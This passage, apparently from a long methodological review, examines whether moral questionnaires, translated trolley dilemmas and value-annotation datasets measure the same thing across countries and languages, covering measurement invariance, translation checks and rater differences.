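The MFQ can fit some groups worse than others even within one country, so translation and national culture may not be the only problems. Artur Nilsson tested the original 30 items on 2,282 Swedish adults, comparing groups by sex, age, education, income, religiosity and politics. Most comparisons reached scalar invariance or came close, with CFI usually dropping by less than 0.01. The clearest problems were at the configural level, where the model fitted badly among people with the least schooling and the lowest incomes. This may be because the MFQ's original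 volunteers were unusually well educated, or because low-income groups in Sweden include more immigrants. Nilsson couldn't separate these explanations because he had no data on ethnicity or country of birth.

The starting models fit less well than they appear to. Nilsson found good RMSEA values but often poor SRMR values, and attributed the mismatch mostly to the number of degrees of freedom. However, he used Amos, which leaves out the factor √G, where G is the number of groups. With four age groups that factor is 2, so including it raises his RMSEA from 0.041 to 0.082, slightly over the usual limit, and removes much of the mismatch.

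But he was right not to worry about low CFI values. When two models have similar degrees of freedom, CFI is roughly 1 − (RMSEA / baseline RMSEA)². Moral items correlate weakly, so the baseline model, which assumes no correlations, isn't very wrong. If its RMSEA is 0.14, a model with a good RMSEA of 0.05 still gets a CFI of only 0.87. By the same reasoning, the MFQ-2's 0.896 isn't very concerning. Impossible correlations like those in the 27-country study are much stronger evidence against a model.

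The study also shows how an overly broad category can cause non-invariance. Nilsson gave 607 of the participants extra items about liberty. When he treated liberty as one foundation, requiring equal intercepts across left, center and right lowered CFI by about 0.03. When he separated freedom of lifestyle from freedom from government, CFI fell by only 0.008. People on the left and right value different liberties, so intercepts differed between the groups when both liberties were combined. Splitting fairness may similarly improve invariance between countries, but the MFQ-2 study didn't test a merged version for comparison.

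### Crime, good and evil

Other moral questionnaires have a similar record. The Morally Debatable Behavior Scale asks how far people think various disputed acts can be justified. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested the scale's three-factor model on 59,482 World Values Survey respondents in 44 countries and found no invariance overall. Some smaller groups of similar countries did better. Six Southeast Asian countries reached configural invariance, the four English-speaking countries reached metric invariance, and only the North American and Australasian countries reached scalar invariance. The study confirmed no level of invariance for seven South American countries, most of which share a language, so a common language and region don't guarantee invariance.

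The Moral Vitalism Scale measures the belief that good and evil are actual forces that can influence people. Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, gave it to 3,202 students. They found no workable model for all eight items, so they dropped the three that deny the existence of good and evil. For the other five, requiring equal loadings across groups lowered CFI from 0.992 to 0.947, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.810. The five items passed an approximate test once the researchers allowed three of the intercepts to vary more widely. They conclude that national averages can be compared.

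Country averages from the rejected exact model correlated at 0.99 with those from the accepted one, which is Rudnev and colleagues' best argument that the choice of model hardly mattered. But both models used the same five items, all of which affirm good and evil, so a national habit of agreeing would raise a country's average in both. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that such a habit may affect the scores, but they dropped the items that could have revealed it.

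The largest gaps are still hard to dismiss. Finland's average was 5.1 units below Japan's, about four times the uncertainty in the estimate, whereas the averages for the United States, Turkey and Japan were within 0.2 of each other. But these averages may not represent whole countries. The American sample, which ranked second of 28, consisted of 100 students in College Station, Texas.

### Which comparisons the evidence permits

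For the two versions of the MFQ, the answer depends on the version and on the kind of comparison:

| Comparison | Original MFQ | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores between countries | Not supported | Best supported for care and proportionality, least for purity |
| Relations with other variables, between countries | Not supported between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies | Supported in 19 nations |
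| Average scores between groups in one country | Mostly supported in Sweden, not between Black and White American students | Supported for men and women in the Ghanaian sample |

Researchers can't fix old comparisons by renaming the scales. An original fairness score doesn't convert into an equality or proportionality score, and the original purity items cover disgust, which the new ones largely leave out. A national average from one version therefore can't serve as a benchmark for a score from the other.

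The evidence for the MFQ-2 also covers only the populations tested. Input from China and India helped shape the items, but neither country was among the 19 nations in the invariance test, so comparing their averages with France's assumes an invariance that nobody has shown for them. For purity, it would be safer to report the items on chastity and virginity separately from the one describing the body as a temple. Readers could then see whether two countries differ on sexual restraint or only in their response to the temple metaphor.

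## Does a translated moral dilemma ask the same question?

Moral vignettes, which briefly describe a situation and ask for a moral judgment, are harder to test for invariance than questionnaires. Many vignette studies record one answer to one story, so researchers have no correlations between items from which to estimate a factor model's loadings and intercepts.

The story may also be familiar in one place and strange in another. Li and colleagues give the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A reader who assumes that parents normally pay for their grown children's households will see parents withholding help they owe, while a reader who assumes the opposite will see a conditional gift. Even with a flawless translation, the two readers may condemn the parents to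 different degrees while agreeing about what parents who owe help should do.

### Order, gaps and levels

Many researchers partly avoid the problem by using several versions of a story in each country. Let $\theta_{vg}$ be how acceptable people in country $g$ find the act in version $v$. The average answer is then roughly

$$\bar{y}_{vg} = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\theta_{vg},$$

where $\tau_g$ covers whatever the translation and local habits of answering add to every version, and $\lambda_g$ is how strongly the answers respond to real differences in acceptability. Subtracting one version's average from the other's removes $\tau_g$ and leaves $\lambda_g(\theta_{1g} - \theta_{2g})$.

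To learn which version people in a country find more acceptable, researchers only need $\lambda_g$ to be positive. To compare the size of the gap between versions across countries, they need $\lambda_g$ to be the same in each country, and to compare the level of acceptance, they need $\tau_g$ to be the same as well. These conditions assume that a translation affects both versions alike, but a badly chosen verb for "push" would affect only the version in which somebody gets pushed.

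### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, judged three older dilemmas, shown in random order. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path.

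On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Support varied widely between countries, especially within Asia. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese participants, but willingness in the United States was among the highest in the West, and willingness in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. Earlier studies that compared only these countries may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

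Awad and colleagues explain the levels of endorsement partly by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can replace old friends with new ones. Where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy, such as approving of a killing. Relational mobility correlated with endorsement at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. But translations and unusual samples do the most harm to comparisons of levels like this one. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32.

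The researchers translated and back-translated the text and showed pictures of both outcomes side by side, but the main article describes no test of whether participants understood the stories. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the order, since confused people would tend to answer all three dilemmas alike. The cause of the order is less clear. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes, but a later article, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they offer no evidence for this. People in all the countries might instead share a norm against pushing others to their deaths.

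### Comprehension checks in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, asked why people find Footbridge so much less acceptable than Switch. One possible reason is personal force, the use of one's own strength against the victim. Another is intention, meaning the victim's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9.

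To isolate the effect of personal force, the researchers compared two versions of the story, one in which the man is pushed with a pole and one in which a switch drops him onto the track. Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. It also lowered ratings in a second story, about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

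An earlier American study had also found that force matters more when the harm is intended. In the Western cluster, force lowered the rating by 1.23 points more when the harm was intended than when it wasn't. The Southern estimate was similar, at 1.00, but just missed the researchers' standard for strong evidence, which required the data to be ten times as likely with the effect as without it. The Eastern estimate was close to zero, but only 323 Eastern participants remained for this test and the researchers had planned for 1,800, so it's still unclear whether the effect exists there.

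The main analysis left out 80.6% of participants, most of them because of the study's strict checks. The researchers accepted only native speakers of the survey's language, and asked participants what had happened in the story and whether the material was confusing. In the Eastern cluster 19.4% called it confusing, compared with 12.3% in the Southern and 9.4% in the Western. The researchers also excluded people who already knew such dilemmas, who made up more than half of the sample.

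The table uses published results to show how much comprehension matters. It gives the drop in acceptability when the victim's death is intended, first for everyone and then after removing people who were careless, confused or inattentive, had technical problems or weren't native speakers. Both columns include people who already knew the dilemma.

| Cluster | Everyone | After the checks |
|---|---|---|
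| Eastern | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Southern | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Western | 0.72 | 1.33 |

The effect of intention in the Eastern sample is 54% of the Western effect when all participants are included, and 68% when only those who passed the attention checks are. A study without the checks would therefore have shown a larger difference between the regions in how much people care about intention. The estimates are imprecise, though, and Bago and colleagues warn that the checks may have removed people who read less well. The remaining participants may be more alike across countries than the populations they come from.

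### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

Trolley studies mostly reach people who have internet access. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. Their vignettes described someone who hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another's bag or broke a food taboo. Versions differed in whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, or in whether they had a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

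Across all societies, the odds of a judgment one point more severe were five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effects in the two Western societies and no significant overall effect on Yasawa in Fiji or among the Himba of Namibia.

To check whether people in those societies had missed the part of the story that called the act an accident, the researchers asked how intentional the act was, how it affected the victim and how the victim would feel. Answers to these questions formed a separate cluster from the moral judgments. The main article doesn't describe the translation procedure, but people on Yasawa, like those in every other society, judged hitting someone much less harshly when it was self-defense or the only way to reach a bucket and put out a fire. They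 evidently followed those stories, which makes a general failure of comprehension less likely.

However, the samples were small. Each society had about 32 participants, and each participant heard only one of the four versions of the theft story, so comparing deliberate and accidental theft within one society means comparing two groups of about eight people. The evidence that societies differ is stronger than the evidence that intent doesn't matter at all in any one of them. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a reply to the study, adds that taking intentions into account can be universal even if it appears in different ways across cultures.

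### The foreign-language effect

Language can change moral judgments even when culture stays the same. In 2014 Albert Costa and colleagues gave Switch and Footbridge to 725 people, either Spanish speakers who had learned English or English speakers who had learned Spanish. Each person was randomly assigned to answer in their native or foreign language. Fewer than a fifth of those who read Footbridge in their native language would push the man, compared with more than two-fifths of those who read it in their foreign language. In Switch, about 80% endorsed the sacrifice in either language. A common explanation is that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone.

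Testing both groups let the researchers separate this effect from that of the wording. Suppose that reading in a foreign language raises agreement by $f$, and that the Spanish text produces $t$ more agreement than the English one. Agreement will then rise by $f + t$ among English speakers who get the Spanish text, and by $f - t$ among Spanish speakers who get the English text. If the increases are 30 and 20 percentage points, $f$ is their average, 25, and $t$ is half their difference, 5. This assumes that $f$ is the same in both groups. Researchers could use the same design to test a translation, since $t$ is the part of the difference that comes from the text.

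Meta-analyses published in 2021 and 2022 found an effect on average, but a smaller one than in the original experiment. Some replications have failed. In 2018, for example, Čavar and Tytus found no effect among Croatian speakers highly proficient in German, which suggests that the effect may fade once a language stops feeling foreign.

Bilingual people's answers to ordinary survey questions seem more stable. Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig (2018), in *Comparative Survey Analysis*, summarize a study by Diana Zavala-Rojas in which bilingual people answered questions about political trust and satisfaction twice, in different languages. The measurements were largely equivalent, although the two versions of each latent variable did not correlate perfectly.

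The foreign-language effect is a reason for caution when comparing countries' scores in the 42-country study. The study's website offered ten languages, which did not include the main language of at least 14 of the countries, among them Italy, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam. Many participants there presumably read the dilemmas in English. If that made them more willing to push the man, their countries' Footbridge scores are too high compared with those of Germany or Japan, where people could read their own language. The ranking of the dilemmas is more reliable, because the effect would shrink the gap between Switch and Footbridge, and every country still showed a gap.

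### Back-translation and team translation

Back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language, catches omissions and plain errors. It also helps researchers who can't read the new language, but they are judging a text that no participant will see. The back-translation of a stiff, word-for-word translation often matches the original perfectly, and a skilled back-translator may fix a clumsy sentence without noticing. *Bu daode* would also pass, because dictionaries translate it as "immoral", even though Beijing students applied it more readily to spitting than to killing.

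Many survey researchers prefer a team procedure associated with the methodologist Janet Harkness. Its name, TRAPD, comes from its five steps:

1. Translation: at least two translators work independently.
2. Review: the translators and a reviewer who knows the subject compare the drafts line by line.
3. Adjudication: one person decides the remaining disagreements.
4. Pretesting: people from the intended population answer the questions and explain how they understood them.
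5. Documentation: the team records its choices and the reasons for them.

Two independent drafts reveal where the original allows more than one reading. Only pretesting checks the story as well as the words. A participant who asks why the man on the footbridge doesn't jump himself, for instance, has missed the clause saying that he is too light to stop the boxcar.

Bago and colleagues combined the two approaches. After translation and back-translation, the translators discussed discrepancies, two non-academics read the text and said how they understood it, and each laboratory proposed adjustments for its own participants. But if one person in ten would misunderstand a sentence, there is an 81% chance that both readers understand it and the problem goes unnoticed at that step.

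Adjustments can also go well beyond wording. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good. The researchers there replaced the trolley with a falling tree. That makes the danger easier to picture, but changing a story can also change how likely the rescue seems or who appears to be at fault. If people elsewhere get the trolley, a difference between the groups could come from the stories.

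### Anchoring vignettes

People may use an answer scale differently even when it is translated well. In the collection edited by Meuleman and colleagues, Wiebke Breustedt notes that respondents in different countries may disagree about how big the step is from "quite a lot of trust" to "a great deal of trust" once both phrases are translated. Anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004, are meant to correct for this. Respondents rate both the thing of interest and a few fixed examples, and researchers interpret the first rating relative to the others.

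In King's best-known case, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did. But they also gave higher ratings to people described as having little say, and after correction for this difference, the Mexican respondents' ratings of their own say were higher.

For a moral dilemma, the anchors could be two acts at different ends of the scale. Suppose people in two countries give these average ratings for acceptability, from 1 to 9:

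| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a neighbor's window out of boredom | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking it to rescue a child from a fire | 8 | 7 |
| Pulling the lever in Switch | 5 | 5.5 |

Pulling the lever is rated 5 in country A and 5.5 in country B, but this difference disappears after correcting for how people use the scale. People in B keep to the middle of the scale, so their anchors are only 3 points apart, compared with 6 in A. The lever's position between the anchors is (5 − 2)/6 = 0.5 in A and (5.5 − 4)/3 = 0.5 in B. A more cautious version of the correction uses only the order of the ratings, in which the lever falls between the two anchors in both countries.

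The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the anchors as for the dilemma, and that both countries find the anchors equally acceptable. The second assumption is a problem for moral judgments. If people in B use the scale as people in A do but are more tolerant of broken windows, the correction will remove a real difference of half a point. Researchers therefore need anchors on which the cultures agree, and independent evidence of that agreement. Anchors also cannot correct yes-or-no answers.

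### Machine-translated dilemmas and tests

Researchers who study language models often need hundreds of translated stories, too many for a team to review line by line. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 translate their Reddit stories into Chinese and Qwen3-235B translate their Chinese stories into English, then checked the results in several ways.

One check was embedding similarity, in which a multilingual model (mBERT) turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts about similar things should get similar lists. Similarity between original and translation averaged 0.71 for the Reddit stories and 0.79 for the Chinese ones, where identical lists would score 1. A very low score can reveal a missing paragraph or a translation of the wrong story. But a single changed word, such as "may" for "must", can reverse a moral judgment while hardly affecting the score. Li and colleagues also found passages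 that kept the original meaning but scored lower because the translator had replaced an idiom or the name of an online platform with a local equivalent.

Two bilingual speakers also checked a sample of the stories. Reviewers can notice a wrong tone or an odd connotation, but only in the texts they read. If reviewers checked 50 translations and found no serious errors, for example, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 50 of the 847 Reddit stories.

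The third check was closer to a test of invariance. Language models scored each story in both languages on moral concerns such as care and loyalty. The scores correlated at 0.83 or higher, and their averages hardly differed. The averages matter because a shift that affected all stories equally would not change the correlation. But a model that misses a connotation in Chinese will also miss it when scoring the translation. Li and colleagues also repeated their analysis with Google Translate and got a similar main result, which makes it unlikely that one translator's quirks produced it.

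Another kind of evidence comes from comparing translated tests with tests written in the local language. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) examines whether a model's score on a translated test predicts its score on a native one. The translated test was MMLU, a large English set of multiple-choice exam questions, machine-translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The study ran 29 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, on these translations and on six native test collections.

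The translated and native tests ranked the models most similarly for Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.89, which means about 94% of pairs of models were in the same order. For SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, the correlation was 0.51, or about 75% of pairs.

Strong models do well on nearly every test, so some agreement between translated and native scores is inevitable. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons, including one with a quiz on Norwegian culture and current affairs. The evidence was fragile in two, one of them the Danish citizenship test, and there was none for SwedishFacts.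 The weaker results may arise because translated questions can't measure local knowledge that the English original never asked about, though the Norwegian result doesn't fit that explanation. SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended answers, which may explain part of its result.

These results concern the ranking of models within one language. If translation made every Estonian question slightly harder, the ranking could stay the same while every model looked worse in Estonian than in English. Comparing a model's moral verdicts across languages means comparing levels, which requires stronger evidence than agreement between rankings. Researchers can use the correct answers to exam questions to spot a faulty translation, but a moral dilemma has no answer key, so a changed verdict could come from either the translation or the model.

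## Who labels value datasets, and in which language?

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers approximate one by asking people which values a text expresses. They then train classifiers on these labels or check language models' answers against them. The labels depend on who read the texts and whether they read the original or a translation.

### Western readers of Chinese and Islamic texts

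*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) presents 9,324 short arguments labeled with values from Schwartz's theory. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise, and a stance for or against the conclusion. The dataset extends an earlier one of 5,270 arguments, 95% of which came from the United States, and raises the share from other backgrounds to 20%.

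| Source | Arguments | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers writing on 71 set topics | 7,368 | English |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU debate website | 1,098 | English proposals only |
| Group Discussion Ideas, a website on Indian news | 399 | English |
| *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic texts | 279 | Arabic, read in Farsi and machine-translated into English |
| Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site | 100 | Chinese, machine-translated into English |
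| *The New York Times* | 80 | English |

People corrected both sets of machine translations before labeling began. Three crowdworkers then read each argument in English and answered 54 yes/no questions about it, one for each narrow value, such as being just. The researchers grouped these values into 20 categories, Schwartz's 19 and one for objectivity. On the newly added arguments, agreement between raters was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A statistical procedure merged the three sets of answers into one, and an expert reviewed 727 arguments the raters disagreed on.

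Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, report that all the raters had a Western background. They could still interpret the same sentence differently. One rater associated universalism with the argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas, while another associated the same argument with achievement and personal security.

Having only Western raters matters most for the translated texts. The Zhihu arguments often received the labels "achievement" and "societal security". This may reflect Chinese debates, what Western readers notice in them, or the choice of topics, since the 100 arguments support or oppose only 12 conclusions.

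Commercial labeling is usually done outside WEIRD societies. Smart and colleagues say that most annotation workers live in the Global South, and ask whether an "inverse WEIRD effect" occurs when these workers label material from and about WEIRD societies.

### Expert teams in nine languages

In *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), 66 annotators labeled 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in the original language. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the work in 2023 and 2024. The texts contain 74,231 sentences in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish. The annotators all had research experience with values. They marked passages that express one of Schwartz's 19 values and recorded whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. Another 21 experts, called curators, resolved disagreements.

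*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example from the guidelines in which a sentence saying that we should be satisfied with what we have counts as humility. The 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire scored an item about not asking for more than you have under tradition. A country's tradition score on that questionnaire and the number of "tradition" labels in its newspapers therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

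All nine teams had the same training and followed the same protocol, which should make their labeling more consistent. Scharfbillig and colleagues concede that experts typically agree with each other only modestly more than other annotators do, but they prefer experts because their judgments stay closer to the theory. This is sensible for a study of Schwartz's values, but experts label a sentence according to the theory, and ordinary readers in Turkey or Bulgaria may understand the sentence differently.

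There is also good reason to have local readers label local texts, because people in different countries may associate the same value with different acts. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research in which people associated protecting the environment with, for example, saving water in Brazil and recycling in Britain. A British annotator might not see an environmental value in a sentence about short showers.

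But each team labeled only texts in its own language, so a difference between teams' labels could come from the texts or from the teams' standards. Touché (2024), the group that used the data for the ValueEval'24 competition, lists differences between the language teams' annotations among the dataset's challenges. These differences may be large. In Yeste and Rosso's test data, 28.3% of sentences originally in English have at least one value label, compared with 54.4% of the others. The English team may have applied labels much more strictly, or its articles may have expressed fewer values.

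### What the English version takes for granted

Many researchers use an English version of ValueEval'24. For example, Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained and tested their classifiers on this version alone. Kiesel (2024), in *ValueEval'24 dataset release (version 2024-02-13)*, announced the labeled data before the automated English translations were available, so the English version attaches labels to sentences that most of the annotators never read. Only 13.9% of its sentences were originally written in English, slightly fewer than in Turkish (15.0%) or Dutch (14.8%).

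Training a classifier on the English translations assumes that each translation still expresses the value the annotator found in the original, and that the nine teams applied the labels to the same standard. Applying the classifier to other English texts, such as a chatbot's answers, also assumes that these texts express values in much the same words as machine-translated Turkish or Greek journalism.

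In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso checked whether translation made values harder to detect. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the sentences that express a value and seldom flags others, and averaged it over the 19 values. Their classifier scored 0.254 on sentences originally in English and 0.320 on translated ones. The translated sentences had an advantage because they contain more value labels, and rare labels are harder to predict. When Yeste and Rosso matched the two groups on the number of values per sentence, the English originals scored higher by 0.001, 0.011 and 0.032 in three training runs. They found no clear evidence that translation hurt detection, but they know of no study that has checked the quality of the translations.

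A consistent mistranslation could pass this test. If the software always translated a Greek word for "honor" as "pride", the classifier would learn to associate "pride" with the Greek team's label. It would then do well on test sentences with the same mistake but mislabel English text whose writer meant pride.

### Russian texts, Chinese dilemmas and story morals

Two moral datasets rely less on English texts and Western raters. CMoralEval (Linhao Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws Chinese moral scenarios from a television program, newspapers and academic articles. Its categories come from Chinese moral traditions and current social norms, so they are closer to emic categories than Schwartz's values are. UniMoral (Shivani Kumar and David Jurgens, 2025) covers moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It also records the annotators' moral and cultural profiles, which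 few such datasets do.

In other recent datasets, language models do part of the labeling. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) started with 70,649 Russian texts. ValueLlama, a model specialized in values, assigned each text one of Schwartz's ten original values, and GPT-4.1-mini also labeled 43,165 of them. The two models agreed on about a third of those 43,165, from which the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, 1,000 in total. Twelve people labeled the texts only after this selection, with two of them choosing a main value for each text.

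The two human raters chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts, which isn't very high given that the researchers had already removed every text on which the models disagreed. Individual raters matched the models' label 78.1% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues also report that at least one rater matched it on 95% of texts, but this adds little, because two independent raters who each match 78.1% of the time would produce the same figure (1 − 0.219² = 0.95). The raters had to pick one of the ten values, whereas GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none", so some of the human labels may be the least bad option.

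In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in many countries for the morals of the same stories. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and used software to translate every summary into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down the moral, which gave 588 morals. Wu and Piper had to replace about 12% of the original answers because they looked too much like AI output.

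Language models assigned the value labels to these human-written morals. GPT-4o found none of Schwartz's ten values in 35.9% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in only 4.8%. Across human and AI-written morals, the two models agreed on 85.3% of their yes/no decisions, which means they disagreed on about 1.5 of the ten values per moral. They ranked the values similarly by frequency, so claims that one value is more common than another are safer than claims about how common either is. Wu and Piper warn against treating the labels as ground truth.

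### When several countries label the same material

Researchers need people from several countries to label the same material before they can tell whether a rater's country affects a label. Two datasets contain such labels, but for offence and hate rather than values.

Aida Davani and colleagues released the D3CODE dataset in 2024. More than 4,000 people from 21 countries judged the offensiveness of about 4,500 sentences and answered questions about the six moral concerns of the MFQ-2. Judgments varied substantially between regions and were related to the raters' own moral concerns. But everyone read the sentences in English, so differences in fluency may have contributed to the variation.

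Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, had people judge material in their own language. They machine-translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five native speakers from each country (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) then judged whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority vote became that country's label. Chinese raters labeled 63% of the memes as hate speech, and American raters 51%. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes, but those from the United States and India matched on only 67%.

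Small groups would sometimes disagree even if country made no difference, so Bui and colleagues drew pairs of random five-person groups from all the countries combined. These pairs agreed on 79% of the memes. Grouping raters by country thus raised disagreement from 21% to 26%. The effect of country may well be larger than five points, because two mixed groups can also disagree when one happens to include more Indians and the other more Americans. Two groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but that would take at least ten raters per meme in each country.

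The researchers also asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries' labels differed. Of the reasons they gave, 5.2% concerned language errors and 84.6% concerned matters such as social norms, history and sensitivity about minorities. Translation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between these two countries' labels, although people explaining a disagreement afterward may overlook a subtle change in connotation.

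Country probably affects value labels too, but we can't estimate how much from these studies. Value labels might vary less than hatefulness labels, because calling a meme hateful condemns it, whereas an annotator can label a text "tradition" without taking a position on it. Or they might vary more, because annotators have to distinguish 19 related values instead of making one yes/no decision.

### From a Greek sentence to a verdict on a model

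Suppose a Greek newspaper reports that villagers showed *filotimo* when they took in stranded travelers. The word combines honor, duty and generosity. The sentence enters a dataset like ValueEval'24, and a researcher eventually uses a classifier trained on that dataset to measure the values in a language model's answers. The meaning of the label can change at five points:

1. **Labeling.** None of the 19 values is *filotimo*. One annotator chooses "face", another chooses "dependability", and the curator settles on "dependability".
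2. **Translation.** The software translates *filotimo* as "kindness". The label is still "dependability", but an English reader would probably choose "caring".
3. **Simplification.** Researchers often merge the "attained" and "constrained" labels, as Yeste and Rosso did. A report that villagers lived up to a duty then gets the same label as one that something prevented them from doing so.
4. **Training.** The classifier learns which English words go with each label. Yeste and Rosso's classifier detected tradition better than any other value except concern for nature, which they attribute to distinctive words about religion, custom and heritage. It might miss the man who tends his family's graves if his story contains no such words.
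5. **Scoring.** The researcher runs the classifier on the model's answers, perhaps after translating them into English, and counts the labels. An answer that merely mentions a value may count as much as one that endorses it.

Errors in the last two steps can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model writes 10,000 sentences each in English and Greek, and 200 in each language express tradition. In English, the classifier correctly flags 100 of the 200 and wrongly flags 100 others, for a total of 200. This gives an F1 score of 0.5, close to the 0.466 that Yeste and Rosso report for tradition. In the translated Greek answers, it again wrongly flags 100 sentences but correctly flags only 60, for a total of 160, so the model appears to express tradition 20% less often in Greek.

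More generally, if $p$ is the true share of sentences that express the value, $h$ the share of those that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of other sentences that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share flagged} = f + (h - f)\,p.$$

This has the same form as the measurement model for a questionnaire item, with $f$ as the intercept and $h - f$ as the loading. Comparing the model's scores in two languages requires the intercept and the loading to be the same in both, just as comparing two countries' averages requires scalar invariance.

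### Which datasets allow a test between countries?

To test whether raters in two countries use a label the same way, researchers need both groups to label the same texts. They also need each rater's labels and country, because a merged label hides any disagreement.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | What a test of value labels between countries still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Touché23-ValueEval | 39 Western crowdworkers | Raters from elsewhere for the same arguments |
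| ValueEval'24 | Nine teams of experts, one per language | Texts labeled by several teams, with each annotator's labels |
| Russian texts | Twelve people, two per text | Raters from a second country |
| Story morals | Two language models | Value labels from people |
| D3CODE | People in 21 countries | Labels for values instead of offensiveness |
| Multi3Hate | People in five countries | Labels for values instead of hate speech |

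Touché23-ValueEval was the only value dataset Homayounirad and colleagues knew of in 2025 that included several annotators' labels for each text. The Russian set now includes them too, but neither dataset allows a comparison between countries. UniMoral's annotator profiles could allow such a comparison for moral dilemmas if people in different countries labeled the same dilemmas. Access can also be an obstacle, since Touché (2024) requires researchers to request the ValueEval'24 files and accept a usage agreement.

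ValueEval'24 may need the smallest addition, because its teams already share training and guidelines. Bilingual members of the Greek and English teams could label the same few hundred untranslated sentences, half Greek and half English. If the English team again found far fewer values, its stricter standard would explain at least part of the gap between 28% and 54%. If the two teams agreed, the gap would more likely come from the texts.

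## Testing whether two groups of raters use a label alike

If Greek and English annotators labeled the same few hundred sentences, researchers could apply the three levels of invariance to their labels. The texts would take the place of questionnaire respondents, since texts differ in how strongly they express tradition just as people differ in how much they value it. The raters, like questionnaire items, would be the measuring instrument.

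Raters respond to cues in a text, such as a mention of ancestors, a religious custom or a family recipe. Let $c_{ik}$ be how prominent cue $k$ is in text $i$, and $w_{kg}$ how much weight raters in group $g$ give it. They perceive tradition with a strength of

$$s_{ig} = \sum_k w_{kg}\,c_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ig},$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ covers inattention and other chance influences. They apply the label if this strength exceeds their threshold $t_g$. The three levels then become:

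- **Configural invariance:** the same cues prompt the label in both groups.
- **Metric invariance:** each cue also has the same weight in both groups.
- **Scalar invariance:** the groups also have the same threshold, so researchers can compare how often each applies the label.

From yes/no labels, we can estimate the weights raters give to cues only relative to the size of the errors. If one group labels less consistently, all its weights will look smaller, even if its concept of tradition is the same. A difference in the weight of a single cue is therefore better evidence of a different concept than a proportional difference in all the weights.

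### Two disagreements with the same agreement rate

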